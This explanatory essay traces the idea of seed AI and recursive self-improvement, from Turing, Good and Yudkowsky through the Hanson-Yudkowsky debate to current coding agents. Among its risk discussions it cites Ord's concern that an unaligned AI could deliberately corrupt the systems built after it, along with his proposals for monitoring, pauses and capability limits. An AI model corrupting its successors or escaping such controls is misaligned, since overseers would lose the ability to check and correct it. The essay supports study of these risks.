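# Seed AI and the point at which a system directs its own improvement

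## What seed AI means and where the idea came from

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence system whose job includes making itself better at its job. The system examines how it thinks, finds a helpful change, and makes it. It then repeats the process with somewhat greater ability, part of which goes into finding the next change. Ordinary software also gets better over the years, but people do the improving, and a better spreadsheet program doesn't make its programmers much more skilled.

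Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" in a mailing-list message of November 1999, *Re: AI*. He described an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can build new infrastructure, by which he meant nanotechnology. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI*, he added that he had published the term more than eight months before, which puts its first appearance no later than March 1999. A longer treatment, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, followed in 2001.

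Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter published in 2007. Self-understanding means the system has a model of its own workings that connects purposes to mechanisms, so it can tell what a piece of its code is for and predict the effect of changing it. Yudkowsky treats self-understanding as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, a program can rearrange code without altering the method the code carries out. At the highest, it could connect an abstract idea of intelligence to observations of its own thinking, and those observations to its source code and stored data. Self-modification means the system can use the model to change the parts that do its thinking. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means the changes also make the system better at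 making further changes.

Several things resemble seed AI but fall outside the definition. One is an optimizing compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions and makes them run faster. It may find many improvements in a program, but it applies a fixed set of routines and leaves the program's design unchanged. Running the compiler on itself does not help much. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives an example in which the compiler might speed itself up by 20 percent on the first pass and 3 percent on the second, then find nothing left to change after a few more. His percentages are only illustrative, but the diminishing gains are plausible because a faster compiler contains no more optimizations than a slow one.

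Learning alone does not make a program a seed AI. A spam filter improves as its users mark messages, but the rule by which it learns stays as its programmers wrote it. In the mailing-list message *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky equates learning processes with weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays constant while the material it works on accumulates. A seed AI undergoes strong self-improvement, in which the improver itself also gets better.

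Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement follows once someone has built a seed AI, and is "not a cheap way to achieve AI." If a simple program could bootstrap itself to intelligence, people wouldn't have to work out how intelligence works, but he saw a chicken-and-egg problem. A weak system can understand only small parts of anything complex, including itself, so early on it could do little more than tune small components against clear measures that the programmers supply. People would do nearly all of the work until the system had a good deal of general intelligence, and only then would the recursion become worthwhile.

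### How the meaning shifted

Later writers have both narrowed and widened the idea. The revision history of *Seed AI*, on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, shows that the entry once described a seed AI as the starting point for a recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do every kind of intellectual work that people do). A later version requires an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention." Under that definition, the program would probably start with minimal intelligence and evolve to the human level or beyond over many iterations. Neither the lack of human intervention nor the minimal starting intelligence fits well with the 2002 text. There, programmers work beside the AI through much of its development, and Yudkowsky expected little from self-improvement at minimal intelligence.

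Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification changes code without making it better, as when a computer virus disguises itself from detection software. Self-improvement tunes a program to its task and surroundings. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, are a common example, and Yampolskiy expects their returns to diminish after the easy gains. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a system that gets better at improving itself and can replace its basic algorithm more than once. Buying more memory does not count, but inventing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 he knew of no working example of RSI. His account makes a strong assumption, that a true RSI system escapes diminishing returns and makes more substantial improvements over time. This makes open-ended progress part of the definition and leaves open whether any system could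 meet it.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses RSI much more broadly, to cover both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. People may do almost all of the work or none of it. The loop may lead to an intelligence explosion, only speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out. Yampolskiy had classed mixed teams of people and programs separately, as indirect RSI, and doubted whether "self-improvement" was the right word if the team's human members stayed unchanged. Ord's usage fits current practice better than a definition based on source-code rewriting, since AI companies, as he notes, increasingly talk of having one system do more of the work of designing its successor.

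The broad sense of recursive self-improvement (RSI) can cause confusion. Someone who announces that RSI has begun may mean only that an AI system writes some of the code at an AI company, while the listener imagines runaway growth. It seems best to keep "seed AI" for Yudkowsky's designed system and to use "RSI" when a system's improvements also raise its ability to make further ones, whether it edits itself or builds a successor. Evidence would still be needed to show whether the gains continue.

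### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that a machine might work on itself is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Alan Turing (1950) wrote that a machine could help write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure. He thought both were possible in the near future. Later in the paper, he compared minds to atomic piles, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea they receive. A small proportion are supercritical, and in these a single idea may grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

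Turing did not answer the question, and he admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument. His chain reaction runs from ideas to further ideas and does not concern self-improvement, but we can likewise ask whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement or to less than one. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, had a similar notion of a critical size for automata that build other automata. A year after that passage, Turing said more bluntly that he expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage to take control, as quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

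I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The well-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

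Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes that condition, but Yampolskiy's quotation ends just before it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not affect his reasoning about design.

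Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set a different threshold in a September 1966 article, which Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints in part. He argued that a program could not improve itself substantially without at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognize an improvement. Programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

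### Four meanings of the transition point

Minsky, Good and Turing all expected something to change at a threshold, but Minsky's threshold was self-knowledge, Good's was design skill beyond the human level, and Turing's was the rate at which one step leads to the next. The phrase "the point at which an AI system takes charge of its own improvement" is still ambiguous in this way. It can mean any of four things, all of which can be illustrated by a student who has a tutor and wants to get better at studying.

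- *Self-access* is a system's ability to read, model and change the parts of itself that do its thinking, as when the student begins to keep track of how she studies and finds that she can alter her habits.
- *Crossover*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work and not from other people's, as when the student's experiments with her own methods start to help her more than the tutor's advice.
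- *Self-amplification* is the condition in which one improvement leads, round the loop, to more than one further improvement of the same size, as when a better way of taking notes brings to light two more changes that are each worth as much.
- *Open-ended self-improvement* is improvement that can continue with no human contribution, as when the tutor leaves for good and each gain still exposes enough new gains to carry the student to the next.

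The comparison is imperfect. A student changes her habits but not her brain, so her progress is closer to weak self-improvement than to strong.

A system can pass some of these points without passing the others. Yampolskiy's compiler works on its own source code, and every gain after the first version comes from its own passes, so in a narrow way it has both self-access and crossover. But it lacks self-amplification, because a gain of 20 percent leads to one of only 3 percent, and the process soon stops. Conversely, a laboratory of people and AI systems might in principle reach self-amplification while the people still did most of the work, as long as each gain in the AI's usefulness let the team find more than one further gain of the same size.

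Good's threshold is also more demanding than crossover, because a machine could do most of the work on itself without surpassing people at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that an AI could improve on its programmers' work before reaching full human equivalence, since it might be far better suited to programming than they are. Someone who uses Good's ultraintelligent machine as the marker may therefore expect crossover to come later than it does.

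### Why the subject bears on catastrophic risk

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was certainly not worried about a seed AI becoming a nemesis of humanity. By June 2001 his position had changed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he considered it possible that AIs would improve far beyond the human level, and very quickly by human standards, with self-improvement as one of several causes. He concluded that safety measures that rely on an AI's limited intelligence might work well for a time but would fail in the long term.

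Ord's reasons for concern are more specific. The first is that RSI would probably speed up the growth of AI capabilities relative to technical safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. AI systems might accelerate safety research as well, but legislation and public debate would still move at about their present pace.

Faster progress would also mean larger jumps between one system and the next. If a developer releases a model every six months and progress becomes four times as fast, each release covers what used to take two years, and society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. The leader's advantage would also grow. A rival three months behind would trail by what used to be a year's progress, and Ord expects a gap of that kind to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

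Ord's remaining concern is that a single unaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. An accidental flaw might be passed on in much the same way. Either could happen without an explosion, or even any acceleration, if an AI system does a substantial part of the work on its successor and people cannot check all of it. Ord thinks that these dangers together might warrant restrictions on RSI, such as careful monitoring, meaningful human control, enforced pauses at set levels of capability and a limit on monthly capability gains. A monthly limit would address the loss of time, the larger jumps and the widening lead, but it would do little to prevent a corrupted successor, which would depend mostly on monitoring and human control.

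## How a seed AI was supposed to take over its own development

In Part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained how a seed AI might gradually take over its programmers' work. In his plan, the designers first build primitive versions of every subsystem they think general intelligence needs, including senses, concepts and deliberate thought, and get them working together before any of them works well.

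*Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list message (Yudkowsky, 2001), began with modest goals. The first milestone was to get the parts working in isolation, and the next was a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would decide in advance what the thought should be, then debug the machinery until it produced that thought. Later they would delete a hand-made symbol such as "three billiard balls" and put the AI in a simulated world where forming the symbol was obvious and useful. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI at roughly that level could learn tic-tac-toe.

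Yudkowsky wanted a complete mind early because even slight intelligence could help build the rest. In humans, by contrast, evolution had accumulated a vast amount of specialized machinery before general intelligence appeared, so intelligence contributed nothing to most of it. Evolution also can't make several changes at once if each is harmful on its own. In the genetic code, for example, 64 codons (three-letter sequences of DNA) stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Assigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would wreck almost everything else in a complex organism unless millions of other changes came with it. Programmers routinely plan coordinated changes, and a seed AI might eventually plan them for itself.

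### How improvements return to the improver

The AI would start with small tasks that have clear measures of success. For example, it might have a routine that searches its memory for anything relevant to the current problem. The programmers would explain the routine's purpose and how to score it, perhaps by search time and the share of results that prove useful. The AI would then try out changes and keep those that raise the score, without having to understand the rest of itself. Yudkowsky thought this help would be worth having even from a weak system, because people get bored with making small adjustments.

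Once the AI has improved the search routine, the routine is partly the AI's own work. Yudkowsky calls this *self-encapsulation*. Until then, the routine's quality depended entirely on the programmers, so making the AI more capable did not improve it. Now, if either the programmers or the AI itself improves the AI's reasoning, the AI can return to the routine and find changes that it missed the first time.

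A second round of improvements does not guarantee a third. If the AI has worked on only 1% of itself, becoming more capable overall lets it improve only that 1% again, and the gain may be too slight to help anywhere else. Yudkowsky expected such gains to be small compared with the programmers' contributions until the AI had reworked much more of itself.

The depth of the changes matters too. In his account, low-level processes give rise to general mental talents, and talents combined with learned expertise give rise to skill in a particular field. A person who practises programming gains expertise, but her neurons work as they did before. A seed AI could use its programming skill to improve its talents, and eventually the low-level processes themselves. Each deeper layer takes more intelligence to improve, so self-improvement would begin in the shallower layers and reach the deepest ones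 much later.

### Why the AI might be good at programming

The plan depends on the AI becoming a good programmer before it is good at everything else. Yudkowsky had several reasons to expect this, and the most distinctive was that an AI could have a sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex. We see the objects in a room without effort, but we have to reason our way through a page of code because our ancestors never needed to perceive code. Designers who understood how senses work could build an AI one for its source code, the internal languages of its thinking and the machine code of its hardware. The AI might then notice a misplaced instruction without having to reason its way to it.

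Speed would also help. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip in 2002 could already carry out billions of steps a second, one after another. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, which a computer might struggle to imitate, but an AI could run simple chains of reasoning far faster than a person.

An optimizing compiler doesn't understand the programs it processes, yet people have largely stopped polishing machine code by hand because the compiler does far more of this work than they would. Yudkowsky thought an advanced AI might work just as tirelessly on the higher levels of a program's design.

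He warned that an AI would not necessarily inherit the strengths of the computer it ran on, any more than a person inherits the traits of an amoeba. Early language models later provided an example, often getting long multiplications wrong while running on chips that multiply billions of numbers a second.

Yudkowsky also argued more generally that if people can build an AI and bring it to roughly human-equivalent intelligence, it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that the AI could never learn to improve its own source code, since people would already have solved that problem. This makes it likely that such an AI could contribute to its own development, but not that it could take over. Solving the problem might take a whole research field decades, and one AI with the general ability of one person might add no more than one person's work.

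### The stages of development

An AI could be advanced in one respect and backward in another, so Yudkowsky described its progress on several scales and called their stages epochs. He gave few examples, so most of the ones below are not his. One scale measures how well the AI understands code.

1. It can change code without changing the method, as a compiler does when it replaces a multiplication by two with a faster addition.
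2. It knows what a piece of code is for. Programmers can build a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first out, from either a linked list or an array. The AI sees that both do the same job and can swap one for the other.
3. It can trace a measure of its own thinking to a particular algorithm. It finds that useful concepts come to mind too slowly, identifies the search method responsible, and invents and tests another.
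4. It can connect the idea of intelligence to its own thinking, code and stored data. It might conclude that it settles on explanations too early, invent a process that generates rival explanations, and fit the process into the rest of the system.

An AI at the top of this scale could invent its own algorithms, but they might be no better than its programmers' versions.

A separate scale concerns whether the AI keeps finding improvements, and Yudkowsky labels the possibilities sparse, continuous and recursive.

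1. The AI has a fixed set of routines, and when it has applied them everywhere it has nothing left to do. A compiler's passes run out in this way.
2. It searches among possible changes, as a chess program searches among moves. Each further gain takes several times as much computing power as the last, and the kind of change never varies. A program that tunes the size of its memory store will never propose a different sort of store.
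3. It always has more possible improvements in view than it has had time to make, like a maintenance programmer with a long backlog. But only the programmers' upgrades make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement.
4. Its own changes sometimes have that effect. After improving how it forms analogies, it might notice that two of its subsystems solve the same problem and could be merged.

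The scale for the division of work runs from almost no help to something near partnership.

1. A programmer with the AI gets no more done than a programmer with an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI improves a handful of its parts. It might trim its routine for matching images and, after a major upgrade, occasionally trim it again. The work is a sign of progress but does not noticeably speed up the project.
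3. The AI does a significant share of the work, perhaps maintaining most of the routines, but nearly all the creative steps, such as a new design for memory, come from the programmers. Yudkowsky calls this "strongly" programmer-dominated.
4. The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement. Both propose new designs for memory, but the programmers' designs are better, or the programmers have more time to produce them. This is "weakly" programmer-dominated development.

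Yudkowsky's remaining scale, for overall intelligence, begins with tools that either do what their programmers specify or learn in a single field. Next come "prehuman" systems, which show some mind-like behaviour. He suggests that a general kitchen robot might count as a prehuman chef, but a toaster oven would not. The last entry is "infrahuman" AI, which has the same basic character as human intelligence but is much weaker overall, though it may excel in a few fields. His suggested test is whether people who talk to the AI recognize a mind on the other end.

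### Beyond the published lists

All of the lists that compare the AI with people stop before it matches them. Yudkowsky pointed out this omission and explained that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo. He said that the AI's contribution to its own development would next equal the programmers' and then exceed it, which is what Bostrom's term "crossover" describes. The scale for recursive improvement would continue to open-ended self-improvement, where progress no longer needs programmers.

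Whether an AI could get that far depends on what Yudkowsky calls the ladder question. At any level of ability, an AI can see a limited number of ways to improve, and the question is whether making all of those improvements would enable it to see new ones. Suppose the improvements it can see would together make it 10 percent more capable, but it needs to be 12 percent more capable to recognize the next set. It will make those improvements and then stop. If programmers supply the missing 2 percent, it can continue, but it may need the same help at every level. If the first set had made it 13 percent more capable, it would have continued without help, at least until the next gap.

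Small differences in the size of the improvements can therefore lead to very different outcomes. Yudkowsky compared the process to a line of dominoes. The weight of one domino isn't enough to predict how many will fall, because that depends on their spacing. Similarly, a test that shows an AI making one valuable improvement to itself doesn't show whether more will follow. We would also need to know what the improved system can find that the old one couldn't, and whether that is enough for the next improvement.

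An AI could also become much more capable without one improvement leading to another. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* proposes a different scale, which runs from hardware through learning to changes in the master algorithm and has around 30 sublevels. Returns diminish at each level, but gains at different levels may multiply. If each of 30 sublevels yielded only a 10 percent gain, the total gain would be about seventeenfold. A large total gain is therefore poor evidence that the improvement is open-ended.

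In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could say where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast progress would be after that. He recommended aiming for general intelligence first but conceded that open-ended self-improvement might not require it, since evolution eventually produced intelligence without having any.

Yudkowsky had acknowledged a similar uncertainty in the 2001 message, which divides the project into three stages. At first the AI would modify itself without intelligence while the programmers worked towards general intelligence. It would then use its intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. After that the programmers' job would become more like teaching, as they brought the AI's skills up to human levels or gave it more hardware. He defined a "hard takeoff" as a rise in intelligence that needs no significant further human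 input and does not stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. The definition sets no time limit, and he stressed that the takeoff need not begin when an AI first edits its own code.

His best guess was that a hard takeoff would come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equalled people, but he wanted programmers to assume that one could begin during either of the earlier stages. He believed he knew how to build enough for a hard takeoff, but he did not know how much of it was necessary. AIs have advantages over people, so an AI might manage without some ability that every intelligent person has. He therefore wanted the essential structure of the safety work in place before the AI wrote its own machine code or became creative in modelling itself, and the work finished before any takeoff.

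### The forecast and what was built instead

In January 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, between 2005 and 2020, and more likely between 2008 and 2015. His correspondent had found an estimate from a year earlier that ran from 2008 to 2025. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky wrote that other AI researchers might make headway by 2020 if he weren't running things, and that he would like to finish by 2005. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of completion by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to be ahead of other, more destructive technologies, but stated that this was not the most likely date.

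The forecast was wrong, as 2020 passed without a Singularity and Yudkowsky's institute never produced a working seed AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay critical of his forecasting record, quotes a similar estimate that the institute's own AI would surpass human intelligence in the same period, "probably around 2008 or 2010." It finds that his technical work from those years had little clear use in later AI development. The essay acknowledges that it covers only a selection of his poor predictions, and notes that he has disavowed his work from before 2003. In July 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that many of his opinions had changed since the 2002 paper, though he still considered it a decent hypothesis about the evolution of human intelligence.

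The error was more than a wrong date, because the most capable AI systems of the 2020s came from a different method. Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* treats a seed AI as a program that works on its own source code, which suits a mind whose abilities lie in the code. A large neural network runs on a fairly short program that people can read, but most of its ability is in the weights, the billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the weights, and no labels show which of them store a memory or form a concept.

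In 2002, Yudkowsky thought neural networks might help support the early stages of an AI, but not substitute for a complete design. He believed intelligence needed many specialized subsystems and that the search for a single essence of intelligence was central to the field's past failures. Large networks later acquired broad abilities through a much more uniform process than he had in mind, although they may well have formed specialized subsystems during training.

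*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* traces the mistake to an outlook closer to traditional programming than to machine learning. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky still imagined a small team in a basement whose new insights produce an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated content, or data. Hanson did not foresee modern neural networks either, but the essay argues that his side of the debate fits the following decade better, because huge amounts of computing power and data proved central. Yudkowsky had listed the ability to absorb new hardware among an AI's advantages in 2002, and suggested that a promising project might attract the money for hundreds of times as much computing power. But he treated hardware as an aid to a good design, when in practice it was a large part of what made the networks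 capable.

Self-encapsulation works differently in a trained network. A seed AI that improves its memory search can use the new version at once, and the routine remains a separate part that it can return to. If a language model writes better training code or selects better training data, its own weights do not change. The benefit appears only in a successor, after a new training run, and is spread through weights that also reflect the rest of its training. The successor can improve the training code again, but each round takes a great deal of computing power, and it is hard to tell which parts of the new system resulted from the old one's changes.

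### Where a coding agent falls on the scales

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run programs and try again when a test fails. It easily passes the stage of swapping one kind of stack for another. It can also trace a slow result to an algorithm, then invent and test a replacement, both in ordinary software and in the readable software around its own model, such as the code that manages its notes. Yudkowsky's highest level of code understanding requires connecting a system's stored data to its thinking. A neural network's stored data includes its weights, and not even its makers can fully connect those to its thinking. If an agent could devise a better training method without making that connection, the scale might measure the wrong thing, but the agent would still not reach the highest level.

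An agent's place on the scale from sparse to recursive improvement depends on what we count as the agent. If it includes the surrounding software, it rarely runs out of possible changes, which fits continuous improvement. If it is the network alone, it does not improve itself between training runs. If it is a whole line of models, its work on a successor might qualify as recursive, but only if that work, and not the researchers' ideas or additional computing power, made new kinds of improvement visible.

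The classification most open to dispute is the division of work between programmers and agents. Agents do far more than a compiler, so the choice is between strong and weak domination by programmers. The share of code an agent writes can't settle this, because an AI may do a significant part of the work under strong domination while people supply nearly all the creativity. To call the domination weak, we would need evidence that the agent contributes the same kinds of research ideas as its human colleagues. AI companies publish figures on such contributions, but they are mostly judging their own systems.

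Many people who talk to a present-day agent would say they recognize a mind, so in overall intelligence it arguably passes the infrahuman test. It is harder to say whether it is still "substantially inferior" to people, because it outperforms most of them at programming but makes mistakes that few of them would make. Yudkowsky expected this unevenness and saw no reason for an AI to have the same balance of abilities as a person. He thought AI below or above the human level was plausible, but he called human-equivalent AI a chimera.

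## Why self-improvement is held to differ in kind from other progress

As part of his plan for a seed AI, Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that full recursive self-improvement had "no analogue in any known process," so neither the evolution of brains nor the growth of human knowledge could show how fast a seed AI would develop. Hanson thought ordinary economic progress was much more like recursive self-improvement than Yudkowsky allowed. They argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the essays with some of the comments.

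Yudkowsky's argument has four premises.

1. Evolution made brains more capable over hundreds of millions of years, but it never became intelligent itself.
2. People then built up knowledge and technology using brains that hardly changed.
3. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would be the first process whose products improve the improver at its base.
4. Past growth is a good guide to future growth only while the improver stays much the same.

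The history of brains, knowledge and economies is therefore a poor guide to a self-improving AI. In 2002, Yudkowsky concluded that a seed AI might at first progress more slowly than human culture, because it would be so weak, and later much faster. By 2008 he also expected an AI to leap far ahead of everything around it within weeks or hours, an event he called "foom." This forecast of rapid progress is a stronger claim than that history is a poor guide, and it needs further support.

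### Evolution as an unchanging improver

Yudkowsky calls evolution a weakly self-improving process. Natural selection acts on a population's genes, and the genetic changes build on one another. Once our ancestors had some language, for example, further adaptations for language became possible and intelligence became more useful. But selection still worked as before, by keeping the variants that left more offspring. Yudkowsky compares this to someone who jumps from island to island, looking for better ones. Good islands tend to lie near even better ones, so the jumper does well, but his legs never get stronger.

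Some products of evolution have changed how evolution works. Sexual reproduction, for instance, lets selection try new combinations of genes from two parents. Yudkowsky accepted that sex, cells and DNA were exceptions, but thought they supported his case. A good programmer might think of such ideas in the first ten minutes of working on a design, yet biologists use them to divide the history of life. If a few simple changes to the process of improvement had such large effects, a system that could change that process freely might have much larger ones.

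Hanson pointed out that if this view is right, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with new kinds of improver, such as natural selection or human culture, and the next largest with changes to an existing improver, such as sex or writing. He checked this against a list of the five most dramatic events in the traditional fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 600 million years ago. Perhaps two of the five changed how evolution works, and none was a new kind of improver.

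Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor. It also records the shapes of bodies, which might take a very long time to reflect a change that made selection more efficient. His count therefore does little to weaken the claim that natural selection stayed unintelligent, which he did not dispute, but it does cast doubt on Yudkowsky's confidence that changes to an improver matter more than everything else.

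### Whether culture already improves the mind

Yudkowsky's second premise is that culture has accumulated while human brains have stayed nearly the same. We have the same kind of prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers had. We have also invented ways to guide our thinking, such as Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. But the person who discovered the theorem could not rewrite his own brain to follow it.

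Eric Baum, who wrote the book *What Is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He thought the main difference between people and apes was that language let people pass on "thought-programs," which many others could then improve. Some of these programs change thought itself, so if he was right, people have been improving their own ability to make improvements for thousands of years. For example, somebody had to discover and teach the axiomatic method, in which a mathematician derives results from a few stated assumptions. Baum suggested that even theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, comes partly from bedtime stories and fiction.

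Baum also doubted that a system has to change its deepest level to become more intelligent. That level might be fixed and very simple, like an auctioneer who knows only how to pick the highest bid, and better bidders would still produce better results.

In his reply, Yudkowsky found it plausible that much of our mental software is cultural, because evolution can add only about one bit of information to the genome per generation. He also accepted that a person who grew up in isolation might not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. But someone who grows up in total darkness ends up blind, and we don't conclude that the light contained the software for seeing. Genes build a visual system that needs light to develop, and they may build a mind that needs culture in the same way.

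Yudkowsky compared advice about thinking to instructions for pulling levers on a machine that nobody built. A person who hears "try to falsify your theories" may become a better scientist, but carving the same words on a rock has no effect on the rock. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols, picked up some of what people teach one another but could never have attended college. Of the auctioneer, Yudkowsky said that it did not matter which level did the work, because an AI could turn its entire intelligence on any part of itself.

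Yudkowsky's most direct answer to Baum was a challenge to try thinking your neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200. Culture can't do that, and Yudkowsky expected that equally large improvements were possible in the brain's basic methods, which culture can't change either.

This shows that culture has limits, but not that it leaves the improver unchanged. The rock and the bonobo show only that good instructions need a good brain. We can't infer from them how much of a scientist's ability comes from each, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Someone who learns algebra can solve problems that were beyond her before, and one of those problems may be how to teach algebra better. Culture therefore seems to improve the improver, but only to a limited depth. A self-improving AI would then differ from us in degree, although the difference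 could be enormous.

### Changing the base of thought

Yudkowsky explained why depth matters by arranging the causes of human achievement in a chain. Evolution produced the brain, the brain's circuits do the thinking, and methods such as science direct the thinking. The result is knowledge, which people use to solve practical problems such as building a bridge. A change near the start of the chain affects everything after it. An AI can change the start of its own chain by solving a practical problem at the end, such as how to search memory better, because the solution can change how the AI thinks.

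Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Many important innovations have widened the range of things that people can change, and each addition creates new ways to improve everything else. He also warned that an AI able to alter its deepest level may lack the wisdom to alter it usefully.

Yudkowsky agreed with the warning. He compared a weak AI with access to its own code to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify the rules it used to modify its rules, but it still ran out of improvements. The third premise therefore requires an AI that is good at redesigning minds and has access to its own code.

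Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to test whether computers, as ordinary tools, were already improving themselves in a strong sense. In the first case, engineers at the chip maker Intel in 2008 have to work with computers from 1998. In the second, they receive sealed computers from 2018 and learn nothing from them except the answers to their calculations. If computers were already improving themselves in a strong sense, progress in chips should slow drastically in the first case and speed up drastically in the second. Yudkowsky guessed that the time chips took to double in power would change only from 18 months to something like 19 in the first case and 17 in the second.

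He had never worked at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected. Chip designers depend on software to lay out and check their circuits, so the real delay from using older computers might well have been longer than a month. The experiment is still right to focus on how much a tool speeds up the production of better tools, since a tool can be useful to everyone in a laboratory without having much effect on that speed.

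### Engelbart's attempt to improve the means of improvement

Hanson began the main debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and why anyone should find the same story more believable about an AI than about a company.

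Robin Hanson thought the closest thing to a real UberTool was the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to increase human intelligence, partly so that people could build better computer tools. He then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968, they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and other tools that would take decades to become common. The team had a head start in perhaps the most powerful technology of the century and a plan for using its tools to improve its tools, though Engelbart never claimed that it would take over the world.

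Engelbart's team never came close to pulling ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

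Yudkowsky instead argued that the effort failed because Engelbart's tools helped only with the visible part of thinking, such as typing and rearranging text, while the brain still had to do the hidden part. If Engelbart expected a word processor to make a writer 20 percent more productive but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work was struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent. The tools couldn't give an ordinary user Engelbart's ability, which might have let that user invent the next tool.

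The team's size also mattered, because the team might be producing only 1 percent of the progress it relied on, with the rest coming from chip makers, universities and other programmers. If its members became 50 percent more productive, their own progress would then speed up by only half a percent. Yudkowsky concluded that a project can pull ahead of the rest of the world only if it does most of the work itself, and that an UberTool could do so if it were itself a mind.

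Both explanations predict that Engelbart would fail, so we can't use his failure to decide between them. They differ over what would have to change. Yudkowsky thought it would be enough to automate the hidden part of thinking. Hanson thought the AI would also have to supply the thousands of small insights, and he saw no reason to expect a grand theory of minds that would replace them. He later compared a mind to a city, which works well because people have got many details right. An AI running as many thousands of copies might do the work of a whole community, but it would still need to test its ideas in practice, and faster thinking doesn't speed up every test.

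### What past growth can predict

Hanson also cited the record of past growth against Yudkowsky's theory. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that were large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Many other inventions let people do more but did not change that rate. He used the three transitions to estimate how much faster the economy might grow after the next one.

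Yudkowsky thought Hanson's estimate of economic growth ignored what the next innovation would be. If it were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, he could believe the economy would double about every seven years. If it were an AI that rewrote its own code, he expected something far faster. Hanson answered that he had never claimed the growth rate would be the same in both cases, and that he was giving an average over innovations whose nature he didn't know.

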